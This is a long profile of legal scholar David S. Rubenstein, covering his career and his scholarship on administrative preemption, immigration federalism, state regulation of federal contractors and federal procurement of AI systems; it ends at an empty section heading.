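# David S. Rubenstein's legal career and his work on AI governance

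## Education, legal practice and teaching posts

David S. Rubenstein is an American legal scholar who writes about constitutional law, administrative law (the law that governs federal agencies) and the regulation of artificial intelligence. He is the William R. Scott Research Professor at the University of Kansas (KU) School of Law in Lawrence. He joined the school in August 2026, after sixteen years at Washburn University School of Law in Topeka. His KU Law faculty profile, *David Rubenstein*, lists his subjects as AI governance, federal preemption, state regulation of federal contractors and the structure of executive power. He is not David M. Rubenstein, the financier who co-founded the Carlyle Group.

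Most of Rubenstein's scholarship concerns which government, and which part of it, should make a given rule. He encountered this question as a practicing lawyer before he wrote about it.

Rubenstein earned a BA in philosophy and English, magna cum laude, from the State University of New York at Buffalo in 1995 and a law degree from Hofstra University in 1998. According to his August 2026 CV, hosted by KU Law, he finished in the top 4% at Hofstra, co-won the law review's 1996 writing competition and was the review's notes and comments editor. He then spent five years as an associate in the New York office of the large corporate law firm King & Spalding, representing major companies in commercial lawsuits.

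In 2003 Rubenstein went from representing private clients to representing the government, as an Assistant United States Attorney for the Southern District of New York. That office prosecutes federal crimes and represents the federal government in civil cases. He specialized in immigration and argued several cases of first impression, meaning cases on a question the court had not yet decided, before the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which hears federal appeals from New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In April 2006 he gave New York's immigration judges a talk on deference, the practice by which one official body accepts another's reading of the law. *David Rubenstein*, a profile by his former school, Washburn Law, lists the talk among his presentations.

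Law clerks research cases and help judges draft opinions, and most take the job soon after law school. Rubenstein had been out for eight years when he began clerking for Judge Barbara S. Jones of the federal trial court in Manhattan in 2006. From 2007 to 2008 he clerked for Sonia Sotomayor, then a judge on the Second Circuit, where he had recently argued for the government. She joined the Supreme Court in August 2009, and the next month he spoke about her at a program in her honor. His first two law review articles, both on immigration law, appeared in 2007, while he was clerking.

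He returned to Hofstra in 2008 as a visiting assistant professor, a temporary post that is often a way into law teaching. For two years he taught administrative law, civil procedure, legal ethics and immigration. In October 2009 he presented a paper on the control of agency power to Hofstra's junior faculty and then to the New York City Bar Association's administrative law section. The *William & Mary Law Review* published it in 2010.

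Washburn hired him that year as an associate professor. He became a full professor in 2015 and held the James R. Ahrens Chair in Constitutional Law from 2020. The law firm Michaud, Cordry, Michaud, Hutton and Hutton endowed the chair in honor of a former Washburn professor. When Washburn gave the chair to an earlier holder, William Rich, it said that such funds let a professor hire research assistants, travel to conferences or bring in speakers (Washburn Law, 2013). In Rich's time the title covered torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) as well as constitutional law.

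Rubenstein taught constitutional law, administrative law, legislation and jurisprudence at Washburn, and later a course on AI and the law. Between 2011 and 2013 he published short pieces for working lawyers in the journal of the Kansas Bar Association, on the ethics of negotiating, hidden data in electronic documents and lawyers who sell their services through Groupon. MarketWatch quoted him on student loans eleven times between December 2017 and February 2023, several times on whether loan companies could use federal law to escape state regulation and lawsuits. Since 2024 he has been responsible for the annual supplement to *Modern Constitutional Law*, a legal treatise.

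Rubenstein moved from Washburn to the University of Kansas School of Law, about 25 miles east. The school welcomed him in its *Faculty News* on November 23, 2026, as one of two new faculty members for the academic year. He teaches much the same courses there as he did at Washburn.

### The Dole Center

For most of his time at Washburn, Rubenstein also directed the Robert J. Dole Center for Law and Government. The center, which is part of the law school, trains students for government jobs and holds public events on law and policy. It is separate from the Robert J. Dole Institute of Politics, which belongs to the University of Kansas.

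Washburn started the center in 2010. The dean, Thomas Romig, said its purpose was to prepare public servants for careers in local, state and federal government, according to *New professor comes to WU Law School* (2010), a report in the student newspaper, the Washburn Review. The school recruited Reginald Robinson as director. Robinson had been president of the Kansas Board of Regents, which oversees the state's public universities, and before that a senior official in the US Department of Justice.

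The money came from Bob and Elizabeth Dole, both former US senators, though it is not clear when. Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president in 1996, earned his undergraduate and law degrees at Washburn in 1952. In a 2023 announcement, *The School of Law building to be named after alumnus*, Washburn Law credited the couple with having "established and funded" the center, along with a professorship and a scholarship for law students with disabilities, but gave no date or sum. Robinson's center, however, was called the Center for Law and Government, and the school still used that name in its *Director's Report for 2014-2015*. The center had Dole's name by September 2018, when the school advertised a lecture by Rubenstein in *U.S. Constitution Day to be Recognized on September 17, 2018*. The Doles may therefore have endowed and renamed an existing center rather than founded a new one.

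Robinson left in the summer of 2014 to direct the University of Kansas's School of Public Affairs and Administration, according to *The New Director of the School of Public Affairs and Administration* in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education. Rubenstein took over the same year.

The job combined teaching with event planning. Through the program, students can earn a certificate in law and government and take externships, or supervised placements in working offices. Topeka's status as state capital helps, since the legislature, the Kansas Supreme Court and many state agencies are close by. Washburn Law's own page on the center, *Fostering excellence in public service*, lists the center's goals as practical training, public programs and new openings for scholarship. The main public program is a yearly symposium held with the student-edited *Washburn Law Journal*, which then devotes an issue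 to articles by the speakers.

In October 2011, before he became director, Rubenstein planned and hosted a two-day conference called "Breaching Borders", on state laws that reach into federal immigration policy. In his first year as director, the center co-sponsored four programs on the police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. A symposium on election law followed in February 2016, and Rubenstein moderated its session on the Voting Rights Act.

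The center first took up artificial intelligence in November 2020, when it and the journal held a symposium titled "Artificial Rights?" on Zoom because of the pandemic. Washburn University (2020) described the event as an inquiry into whether AI can have rights as well as infringe them. Rubenstein presented his work on government purchases of AI. Three years later the center held a symposium on AI and the Constitution. One panel discussed individual rights such as due process, privacy and free speech, and Rubenstein sat on the other, about federal and state regulation, according to the program in Washburn Law's *AI’s Constitutional Moment*. It is unclear how far he chose these topics himself, since the journal's student editors were joint hosts, but both events fell within his own research.

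In his last two years as director, Rubenstein and the center took part in public events on fusion voting, which was the subject of a pending lawsuit in Kansas. Fusion voting lets two or more parties nominate the same candidate, so a small party can support a major-party politician under its own name. Kansas bans it. In March 2025 the center held an afternoon event on fusion voting with New America, a think tank in Washington, and Washburn University (2025) noted in its announcement that a challenge to the ban was under way. On February 20, 2026, four days before the Kansas Court of Appeals was due to hear that case, *United Kansas Inc. v. Schwab*, Rubenstein was one of three speakers at a press briefing on it. Washburn Law favored the challenge in its notice of the briefing, writing that a ruling against the ban could strengthen voters' freedom of speech and association.

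It is unclear who directs the center now. Rubenstein's August 2026 CV dates his directorship "2014–Present", but his KU profile and his contributor page at the online law and policy journal Just Security, *David S. Rubenstein*, describe it as a past role. Those two biographies share most of their wording, so they count as one piece of evidence. Washburn still listed him as director on the center's page in July 2026, before he left. The center held its next symposium, on the independence of judges, on November 5, 2026, but the program in Washburn Law's *Guarding the Bench* lists no director, and no announcement of a successor had surfaced by early December. The CV entry is probably out of date, since it appears under Washburn, where Rubenstein lists his professorship as ending in 2026, and it would be unusual for a professor at one law school to run a center at another.

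### Work for the American Bar Association

Rubenstein's main professional service has been in the American Bar Association, the largest national organization of US lawyers. Its Section of Administrative Law and Regulatory Practice is for people who work for, sue or study government agencies. He was editor-in-chief of the section's quarterly, *Administrative & Regulatory Law News*, from 2016 to 2020, and the section named him its Volunteer of the Year in 2020 for that work. His CV lists him as the quarterly's managing editor from 2021 to the present.

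He also wrote in the quarterly about his own subjects. In spring 2019 he wrote about student loans as a contest between federal and state authority. In January 2024 he wrote about AI and the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's rule that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic or political importance.

From 2022 to 2025 he sat on the section's council. He was also a mentor in its Program for Prospective Administrative Law Scholars, which is meant to bring a more varied group of people into law teaching. In spring 2021 he and another law professor, Jill Family, organized an online symposium about a new book on the president's power over immigration. It appeared on a blog that the section runs with the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Outside the association, he has served since 2025 on a committee that advises the Kansas courts on AI.

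### Four constitutional terms

Rubenstein's research depends on four ideas from American constitutional law, and a car's seat belt is enough to explain them all.

*Federalism* is the constitutional division of power between the national government and the states. For example, federal rules require carmakers to put seat belts in new cars, but each state decides whether drivers must wear them. Kansas fines adults who do not buckle up, while New Hampshire has long left the choice to them. *Federalism & Algorithms*, Rubenstein's 2025 article, describes the same pattern in AI policy, where federal and state institutions strike different balances between innovation and regulation.

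*Separation of powers* is the division of national power among Congress, the president and the courts. For example, Congress passed a statute on car safety in 1966 but left technical standards, such as those for seat belts, to the executive branch, where an agency in the Department of Transportation now writes them. A carmaker that thinks the agency has gone beyond what the statute allows can sue, and judges decide. Federalism, by contrast, is about which level of government acts.

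Federal and state laws sometimes conflict. Under the *Supremacy Clause*, in Article VI of the Constitution, the Constitution, federal laws and treaties prevail over state law. The displacement of state law by federal law is called *preemption*. Suppose Kansas passed a law that required a different belt in new cars from the one in the federal standard. The 1966 statute lets a state regulate the same aspect of a new car's performance only with an identical standard, so the Kansas law would have no force. The fine for not buckling up would still apply, because it governs what drivers do and not how companies build cars. Much of the argument in a preemption case is about which state laws federal law displaces.

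In this example Congress stated in the statute that it displaces state law, which lawyers call express preemption. Courts also find preemption without such a statement when nobody could obey both laws at once, when the state law would obstruct the purpose of the federal one, or when federal regulation of a field is so thorough that it leaves the states no room. Implied preemption gives judges more discretion because they have to infer what Congress meant from a text that does not address the point.

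The seat belt example also raises the harder question of whether a federal agency should have the power to override a state's law. Congress passed the statute, but unelected agency officials wrote the standard that would override the Kansas law. Rubenstein spent much of his first decade as a scholar on this question.

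## Research on agency power, state law and immigration

### Can an agency override state law?

The Supreme Court has long let federal agencies override state law where the statute passed by Congress does not do so by itself, a practice that lawyers call *administrative preemption*. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), for example, a driver sued Honda under state law for designing her car without an airbag. The Court found that Congress had not blocked such suits by statute. But it ruled for Honda because a federal regulation had let carmakers choose between airbags and other devices at the time, and the suit would have defeated the purpose of giving them that choice.

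Agencies sometimes displace state law on purpose. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) once barred cities from setting stricter technical standards for cable television than its own, although Congress had not expressly authorized the ban. The Supreme Court upheld it in *City of New York v. FCC* (1988), reasoning that the "Laws of the United States" in the Supremacy Clause include regulations that an agency has properly adopted under a statute. In *The Paradox of Administrative Preemption*, Rubenstein (2015) objected that the Court had never explained why the clause covers regulations.

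Rubenstein had first attacked the doctrine three years earlier, in *Delegating Supremacy?* (2012). He started from the text of the clause, which covers federal "Laws" only if they are "made in Pursuance" of the Constitution. He took these laws to be statutes, which both houses of Congress must pass and the president may veto. Earlier drafts of the clause support this reading, since they referred to "legislative acts" and "Acts of the Legislature". Rubenstein later pointed out that no evidence suggests the committee that changed the wording was doing more than tidying the style. He also relied on the law professor Bradford Clark, who ties the clause to the bargain that gave small states equal votes in the Senate. On Clark's account, the small states agreed to federal supremacy on the understanding that every new source of supreme law would need the Senate's participation, but an agency can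 issue a regulation without a Senate vote.

There was also the political objection that states can fight a bill in Congress, whose members answer to voters back home, but lack that leverage over unelected agency officials.

*Delegating Supremacy?* proposes separating two powers that the Court has treated as going together. Congress could still let agencies make policy, but it could not let them override state law. An agency's rule would be a national default, applying in each state unless that state adopted a conflicting standard. Only Congress could override the state's standard, by statute. In the cable case, New York could have required better signals than the FCC did until Congress passed a law to prevent it.

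Rubenstein expected agencies to take states more seriously if a state could opt out. He admitted that rules would vary more from place to place and that Congress would have to settle more preemption questions than anyone might reasonably expect of it. He accepted both drawbacks because he thought uniformity has no value in itself and Congress remains free to choose it. This is probably the weakest part of the proposal. Congress hands technical questions to agencies largely because it lacks the time and foresight to settle them, so its power to step in is least useful in the fields where agencies do the most work.

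The 2015 article turned the objection into a dilemma, which runs as follows:

1. Under the Supremacy Clause, state law gives way only to the Constitution, a treaty or a federal "Law".
2. A regulation is neither part of the Constitution nor a treaty, so it must count as "Law" if it is to displace state law.
3. The Constitution gives all legislative power to Congress, and the Supreme Court insists that Congress cannot give that power away. The Court lets agencies make binding rules on the theory that they are exercising executive power when they do so.
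4. If a regulation is "Law", then the agency has arguably made law in breach of the separation of powers. The regulation is void, and a void regulation displaces nothing.
5. If a regulation is not "Law", the agency has stayed within its powers, but the regulation seems to fall outside the Supremacy Clause. The state law stands.

Administrative preemption therefore seems to require that the same regulation count as law for federalism but not for the separation of powers. Rubenstein called this a hypothesis because much depends on how one reads the Constitution.

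Steps 1 and 2 rely heavily on what the framers meant, which many judges and scholars do not consider binding. For them, Rubenstein offered a second argument based on the Court's own decisions. During and after the New Deal of the 1930s, the Court relaxed two old limits on federal power. It let Congress give agencies broad policymaking power, on the theory that agencies do not make law. It also mostly stopped enforcing the boundary between federal and state authority, on the theory that states can protect themselves when Congress legislates. Rubenstein treated these theories as conditions for relaxing the limits and argued that the Court should keep to them. Administrative preemption is in tension with both theories because agencies act as lawmakers toward the states and do so outside Congress.

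The best reply disputes step 5. Clark and another law professor, Michael Ramsey, share Rubenstein's reading of "Laws" but suggest that a regulation need not be one, because when an agency acts under a statute, the statute is the supreme law and the agency only carries it out. Rubenstein answered that this is the professors' theory and not the Court's, and that tracing an agency's power back to Congress does not settle whether Congress may delegate the power to override states. The second answer is stronger than the first, which is weak because the Court could adopt the theory at any time.

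Seidenfeld and Hawkes (2014), in *A Positive Defense of Administrative Preemption*, found support for agencies in two early Supreme Court cases. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the directors of a national bank had opened a branch in Baltimore, and the Court stopped Maryland from taxing it. In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), a federal officer had licensed a steamboat that New York law kept out of the state's waters, and the Court ruled for the boat's owner. Rubenstein replied that the Court credited Congress in both cases. In *Gibbons*, it pointed out that Congress, not the officer, had supplied the words of the license.

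But if that reply is right, and a statute can displace state law once an official has filled in a detail such as where to put a bank, then Clark and Ramsey can claim the same for a modern regulation. Rubenstein can still say that today's agencies fill in far more than details. The disagreement is then about how much Congress must decide for itself, which is a matter of degree and harder to present as a contradiction.

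Other defenders rely less on the text. Henry Monaghan of Columbia concedes that "Laws" originally meant acts of Congress but thinks that enforcing this meaning now would upset too much settled law. In *Administrative Law's Federalism*, Galle and Seidenfeld (2008) argued that agencies are often more democratic and deliberative than Congress, or that courts could make them so. In *Administrative Law as the New Federalism*, Metzger (2008) looked to the ordinary rules that bind agencies, such as the duty to invite public comment and give reasons, to protect states.

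Rubenstein granted that practical arguments may be the best defense of administrative preemption, and perhaps the only one, but said they do not cover every use. An agency that issues a policy without public comment, for example, can hardly claim the benefits of deliberation. By then he was also less insistent on his own remedy, listing it beside three milder ones: requiring Congress to authorize preemption clearly, giving states more say in agency procedures, and having courts review agencies' preemption decisions more strictly. His other 2015 article on the subject, *Administrative Federalism as Separation of Powers*, compared how such proposals would affect federalism and the balance among the federal branches.

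Rubenstein has also joined Ernest Young, a law professor at Duke, and others in Supreme Court amicus briefs (arguments from people who are not parties to a case) on agency preemption, according to the CV hosted by KU Law. Young is the more cautious of the two. He wrote in 2008 that it was probably too late to insist that agencies cannot make supreme federal law.

### *Monsanto v. Durnell*

The paradox came up in a Supreme Court opinion in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), a case about the weedkiller Roundup. John Durnell had used Roundup for about 20 years and blamed it for his non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. In 2019 he sued its maker, Monsanto, in a Missouri court for failure to warn, arguing that Missouri law required a cancer warning on the label. A jury awarded him $1.25 million.

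The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves pesticide labels and had never required such a warning. It first registered products containing glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, in 1974 and has repeatedly concluded that glyphosate is not likely to cause cancer, but the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as a probable carcinogen in 2015. Once the EPA approves a label, the manufacturer must use it until the agency approves or requires a change.

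On June 25, 2026, the Court ruled 7–2 that federal law preempted Durnell's claim. The federal pesticide statute forbids states to impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the approved label was itself a federal requirement, so a state could not require a warning that the label lacked. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented. In her view, the relevant federal requirement was the statute's general rule that labels carry adequate warnings, and Missouri law required nothing more. According to Hjelmaas's Iowa State University summary, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, the decision rules out the main claim in thousands of Roundup lawsuits.

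Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority opinion in full and wrote a concurrence that no other justice signed. He raised three constitutional doubts about the pesticide statute. One was whether agency action can preempt state law, and he quoted both halves of the dilemma from the conclusion of Rubenstein's 2015 article. The Supreme Court did not decide this question, and Thomas's concurrence does not bind other courts. Thomas noted that the parties had taken this form of preemption for granted.

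Thomas did not go as far as Rubenstein had in 2012. He accepted that where courts give agency action the force of law, a state should probably not force a company to do the opposite. He thought the problem starts when Congress lets agencies make such rules. Rubenstein would let agencies keep making rules and take away only their power to override states, partly because he thinks challenging delegation itself would be futile.

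Rubenstein was criticizing administrative preemption, which he had defined as agency action that displaces state law where nothing in the statute does so. *Monsanto* only partly fits that definition, because Congress had written a preemption clause and the EPA supplied the requirement that the clause protected. Clark and Ramsey could explain that result without calling the label a "Law". The citation brought a justice's attention to Rubenstein's question, but *Geier* would be a better test of his argument.

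### Immigration

Rubenstein first described the paradox in an article about immigration, his specialty as a government lawyer. His two 2007 articles were closer to that practice. *Restoring the Quid Pro Quo of Voluntary Departure* was about the bargain in which an immigrant agrees to leave by a deadline to avoid a formal deportation order. Two federal appeals courts cited it, the Eighth Circuit in *Al Milaji v. Mukasey* (2008) and the Seventh Circuit in *Almutairi v. Holder* (2013). *Putting the Immigration Rule of Lenity in Its Proper Place* was about the rule that courts should read unclear deportation laws in the immigrant's favor. The Fourth Circuit cited it in *Espinal-Andrades v. Holder* (2015), and the Eleventh Circuit in *Patel v. U.S. Attorney General* (2019).

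In his later immigration articles, as in his work on agencies, Rubenstein asks which institution acted and by what procedure, and he tries to keep those questions separate from whether the policy is good. He also considers federalism and the separation of powers together, because a president who bypasses Congress bypasses the institution where states are represented. In *Immigration Structuralism*, Rubenstein (2013) warned that letting one's views on immigration decide who holds power is "a dangerous (even if principled) means to an end".

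In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Obama administration challenged an Arizona law that gave the state's police a larger role in finding and arresting immigrants without legal status. It argued that the law conflicted with federal statutes and the administration's own enforcement priorities, which focused on groups such as criminals and repeat immigration offenders. Those priorities were internal policy and not legally binding. The Supreme Court struck down three of the four provisions before it, leaving in place a requirement that police check the immigration status of some people they stopped. One of the provisions it struck down allowed some arrests without a warrant, and the Court objected in part that police could make them "without any input from the Federal Government".

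Justice Samuel Alito found it "remarkable" that the administration thought its priorities could preempt state law, because priorities "are not law". The majority never directly answered him, and Rubenstein read the decision as leaving the issue unsettled. If priorities can preempt state law, a new president can change what states may do by revising a memo, without a vote in Congress or public comment.

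Rubenstein agreed with Alito that nonbinding enforcement policies cannot displace state law, although a statute can. He also worried that letting a president's priorities override state law would give Congress less reason to pass immigration laws and presidents more reason to act without Congress.

His other example was Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), the 2012 program that let certain immigrants who had come to the country as children stay and work for renewable two-year periods. When federal immigration agents sued to stop DACA, the administration replied that the program did not make law but only used the president's discretion over whom to pursue. Months earlier, in *Arizona*, the administration had argued that its use of this discretion displaced state law. Rubenstein thought the administration could not hold both positions. The issue soon arose in practice when Arizona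 refused driver's licenses to people in the program and the American Civil Liberties Union sued, claiming the refusal violated the Supremacy Clause. Federal courts later blocked Arizona's policy.

Hiroshi Motomura, a UCLA law professor whom Rubenstein has thanked as a mentor, makes the fullest case for the other side. Rubenstein (2016) reviewed Motomura's book *Immigration Outside the Law* (2014) in *Black-Box Immigration Federalism*. Immigration federalism is the role of states and cities in immigration policy and the law that limits that role. Motomura's rule is that federal law overrides any inconsistent state or local law. Rubenstein argued that this rule, though it resembles the ordinary Supremacy Clause, works like a black box because it conceals what counts as "federal law". Motomura uses the term to include enforcement policies that do not bind the federal government itself, and these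 can outweigh statutes passed by Congress.

Motomura takes this position because Congress has made far more people deportable than the government could ever deport, so the law that immigrants live under depends on whom officials choose to pursue. In his view, a decision not to enforce is part of federal policy, and a state that enforces the law anyway contradicts it. He also fears that local police will discriminate, and he would block local enforcement before that can happen. He would still let cities and states adopt policies that welcome immigrants, such as in-state college tuition, because these are less likely to conflict with equality.

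Rubenstein answered that immigrants should be wary of this arrangement even if it helps them at first, because it gives power to whoever runs the executive branch, and a later president could use that power against them. He published the review in April 2016, nine months before Donald Trump took office. His warning is persuasive as a prediction about politics, but it does not refute Motomura's description of how immigration law works. A statute that officials enforce against only a fraction of the people it covers is a poor guide to federal policy, but courts would still have to rely on it under Rubenstein's approach.

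This dispute stems from a more basic question about whether immigration should follow ordinary constitutional rules at all. For more than a century the Supreme Court has applied special doctrines to immigration, a practice scholars call immigration exceptionalism. In *Rethinking Immigration Exceptionalism(s)*, a post on a *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, Rubenstein wrote that if Trump's proposed temporary ban on Muslim immigrants were constitutional, exceptionalism would be the reason. In 2018 the Court upheld a later version of the ban, which restricted travel from particular countries.

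Rubenstein and another law professor, Pratheepan Gulasekaram, studied the problem at length in *Immigration Exceptionalism* (2017). While they were working on it, Rubenstein said that courts treat immigration as special in some cases but not others, which leaves no clear guide to which constitutional rules they should relax. This matters to his disagreement with Motomura because a president's priorities might override state law in immigration even if they could not elsewhere.

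Rubenstein's *Immigration Blame*, published in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2018, is about the politics of the immigration system and how the people who run it blame one another. The next year, he and Gulasekaram wrote about privately run immigration detention, which led him to study the law of federal contractors.

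## From federal contractors to government purchases of AI

Private companies run the centers that hold more than 70% of the roughly 40,000 immigrants in federal detention each day, according to *Privatized Detention & Immigration Federalism* (Rubenstein and Gulasekaram, 2019). Because the companies are private, federal open-records law, most constitutional limits and the rules that bind agencies do not apply to them. The government sets standards for the centers and inspects them, but it needs the beds, so it has little reason to punish a company that falls short. Rubenstein and Gulasekaram asked whether states could hold the companies to account instead.

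Some states tried to oversee immigration detention, and others helped the companies that ran the detention centers. California told its attorney general to inspect and report on every immigration detention center in the state. Texas created a license for family detention centers that waived some of the state's usual rules for children's residential centers, so that the federal government could keep parents and children in custody together. The Trump administration sued over California's inspections but did not challenge the Texas license, although Rubenstein and Gulasekaram thought the license was arguably more intrusive. They also warned immigrant advocates that a victory in one state could hurt them in another. If federal law lets California inspect a center, Texas can use the same reasoning to defend its license.

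### Can a state regulate a federal contractor?

A state that wants to regulate such a company has to get past both preemption and *intergovernmental immunity*, the rule that a state may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or those who deal with it. The rule goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland*, the national bank case.

The ban on direct regulation protects the government and its "instrumentalities", bodies so closely tied to it that they are in effect part of it, but not ordinary contractors. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), for example, the Court let a state tax a company that managed a federal atomic laboratory. The ban on discrimination also protects contractors. A state can hold a private detention center to the same fire code as comparable buildings, but it cannot write a harsher code for federal contractors alone.

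Rubenstein thinks courts have no objective way to decide what counts as comparable. Immigration detention is legally civil but looks much like prison. A judge could compare a detention center with criminal jails, other civil facilities or mental hospitals, and might reach a different answer with each comparison.

In *Supremacy, Inc.* (2020), he proposed excluding contractors from the rule. States could then regulate them, even on worse terms than other companies, unless Congress decided otherwise. He complained that contractors share the government's immunity even though, as private companies, they escape the Constitution's limits on government.

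He also wanted to end what he called "preemption by contract". In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor can escape liability under state law if it followed precise specifications that the government had approved. In such a case, the contract creates the conflict with state law, and no statute displaces that law. Rubenstein's objection extends his argument about agencies, because a contract is even harder to describe as a "Law" than a regulation is. Sotomayor had written in 2005, two years before he clerked for her, that there was "no constitutional basis" for making contract terms supreme over state law. Bradford Clark, on whom Rubenstein had relied in 2012, defends the result in *Boyle* by arguing that state law conflicts with the constitutional powers Congress used to authorize the work. Rubenstein answers that there would be no conflict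 without the contract.

Rubenstein conceded that some states would overregulate, that contractors would pass on the cost, and that Congress might fail to act when it should. But he argued that federal contracting has money and bipartisan support behind it, so if Congress will not vote to protect contractors, the case for protecting them may be weak. That conclusion is hasty, since bills fail for many reasons other than their merits. His better answer is that existing federal statutes would still preempt a state law that seriously obstructed a federal program.

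His companion article, *State Regulation of Federal Contractors* (2020), makes a more modest argument about student loans. The Department of Education hires private companies to collect more than $1 trillion in federal loans, and several states had passed laws to protect borrowers from them. In 1990 the Supreme Court split 4–4 on whether a state law that treats everyone alike can violate intergovernmental immunity at all. Rubenstein argued that it cannot, and that courts should ask only whether federal law preempts it. He also noticed that the loan contracts told the companies to obey state law. The government was arguing that a contract could displace state law but could not preserve it, which he thought it needed to explain. The CV hosted by KU Law lists three rulings that cite this article, from 2021, 2025 and 2026, and one that cites *Supremacy, Inc.*

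### California's ban on private detention

The ruling that cites *Supremacy, Inc.* concerned Assembly Bill 32, a 2019 California law that banned private detention centers in the state, with some exceptions. Private companies supplied about 96% of the detention space used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) there. The law exempted contracts made before January 1, 2020, but not their extensions. Less than two weeks before that date, ICE signed contracts worth nearly $6.5 billion with the companies that ran its four California centers. One of the companies, the GEO Group, then sued, and so did the United States.

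The trial judge, Janis Sammartino of the Southern District of California, ruled first, in *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Newsom* (2020). On direct regulation, she found that the law bound the person operating the center, which was GEO and not the United States. She also found that GEO was not a federal instrumentality, because it worked for profit and nothing showed that the government could supervise its staff directly. She cited Rubenstein here only for the point that the Supreme Court uses tax cases and regulation cases interchangeably, which let her rely on the tax cases, and she did not adopt his reform.

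On preemption, she found no statute clearly showing that Congress wanted ICE to use private companies, so she let the ban stand for ICE's centers. But Congress had specifically authorized the US Marshals Service, which holds people facing federal charges, to use private jails where public ones were short of space. She therefore blocked the ban for that agency, and California did not appeal that part. Rubenstein would have courts decide such cases much as she did, based on what Congress had enacted.

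The Ninth Circuit disagreed about ICE in *The GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022). Eight of eleven judges found that the ban probably violated the Supremacy Clause and sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether to block it. They reasoned that a state may tax a federal contractor and apply many other laws to it, but may not override the federal government's choice of who does its work. Without private centers, ICE would have had 220 beds in California under its agreements with local governments. The majority thought this effect amounted to state control of federal operations, even if the law treated all private operators alike. Chief Judge Mary Murguia wrote in dissent that the law neither regulated the federal government nor discriminated against it.

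New Jersey went further and banned the state, its local governments and private parties from signing or renewing contracts for immigration detention. CoreCivic, another detention company, sued, and the Third Circuit (2025) ruled for it. The court reasoned that New Jersey had destroyed a market in which the federal government was the only buyer. It also found that the state intended to obstruct federal detention.

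Rubenstein criticized both appeals rulings in *Within Bounds* (2026), an article for the legal website Lawfare. He wrote that the Supreme Court has generally allowed neutral state laws even when they heavily burden the federal government, and that Congress should preempt such a law if the burden is too great. He objected most to the Third Circuit's inquiry into motive. A legislature's many members seldom share one motive, and the Supreme Court has looked at how a state law treats the government, not at why the state passed it. In *Davis v. Michigan Department of Treasury* (1989), the Court called the state's reasons for a discriminatory tax "simply irrelevant".

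*Davis* does not fully support Rubenstein. The Court held there that a good motive could not justify a discriminatory law, but it did not decide whether a bad motive can invalidate a neutral one. New Jersey had also written its aim of preventing detention contracts into the statute, so the judges had to guess less about its purpose than he suggests. His point about Congress answers only half of the Ninth Circuit's decision on California's ban, because the majority also found the ban preempted. Congress had given immigration officials broad discretion over where to detain people, and the majority thought that was enough to displace the ban, whereas Sammartino had wanted a clearer statement from Congress.

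States have had more success regulating the centers than closing them. Detainees in several states sued over work programs that paid as little as $1 a day, and in 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that Washington's minimum wage applied to detainees at a GEO center. Rubenstein writes that states can usually apply other rules too, including those on health inspections, fire safety, zoning and the licensing of medical staff. He is more cautious in his 2026 article than in *Supremacy, Inc.* He treats the ban on discrimination as settled law and does not repeat his call to stop applying it to contractors.

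### Buying AI

*State Regulation of Federal Contractors* appeared in November 2020, the same month Rubenstein spoke about government AI at Washburn's symposium. In a blog post based on the talk, *Acquiring Ethical Algorithmic Governance* (2020), he noted that the FBI was using AI to enforce the law, the Social Security Administration to decide benefit claims, and the Department of Homeland Security to regulate immigration.

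Rubenstein does not appear to have explained in print why he took up AI, but the order of his publications suggests that the subject grew out of his work on contractors. One of his first AI pieces, from January 2021, is titled "The Outsourcing of Algorithmic Governance". The two subjects also raise similar problems. A detention company decides who goes into solitary confinement because its contract leaves the decision open, and a software company can make decisions for an agency in much the same way.

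Rubenstein set out this concern in *Federal Procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a report on government purchases of AI written for the Great Democracy Initiative, which develops policy proposals. According to the Roosevelt Institute's summary, an agency that buys AI is often buying its designers' policy choices, in an almost unregulated market.

Suppose an agency buys software that scores disability claims for signs of fraud. The agency investigates any claim that scores above a cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more fraud but delays more honest claimants. If the vendor's engineers choose the cutoff, they have made policy for the agency, perhaps without any official noticing.

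The report proposed three changes:

- The government would keep an inventory of the AI systems that its agencies use.
- An agency would write a report on the risks of an AI system before acquiring it.
- The regulations on choosing a vendor would make ethics one of the considerations.

*Acquiring Ethical AI* (2021) extends these reforms to the whole purchase, from planning through inviting and evaluating bids, choosing a vendor and carrying out the contract. For the fraud software, the agency might study the danger to honest claimants before inviting bids, ask each bidder for error rates, weigh those rates along with price and keep checking for errors after delivery. Rubenstein's CV lists the article in volume 67 of the *Florida Law Review*, but the journal's page lists it in volume 73, which fits the 2021 date.

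Federal law already forbids agencies from outsourcing "inherently governmental functions". In *Retooling the Acquisition Gateway for Responsible AI* (2022), Rubenstein admitted that this limit is notoriously vague but thought it could, and arguably should, stop agencies from leaving choices about values to vendors.

Rubenstein hoped that purchasing rules would also change what companies build. In a January 2021 post for a Yale Journal on Regulation blog, he called procurement law a potential "checkpoint and catalyst" for ethical AI. An agency can reject a product that fails its standards, which gives vendors that want federal contracts a reason to compete on safety and fairness as well as price. He did not expect procurement law to solve every problem with government AI.

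The government can use its purchases to shape the AI market only if it has a real choice of vendors. Vanderbilt University's *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement* (2024) warned that a few companies dominate chips, cloud computing and data, and that federal contracts could entrench them. Rubenstein had described a similar problem in immigration detention, where three companies controlled about 95% of the private beds and ICE seldom punished them.

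Since 2022, Rubenstein has been a corresponding member of the AI policy committee of IEEE-USA, which represents American engineers. In the summer of 2023, he discussed federal AI purchases with congressional staff.

### Federal AI purchasing since 2020

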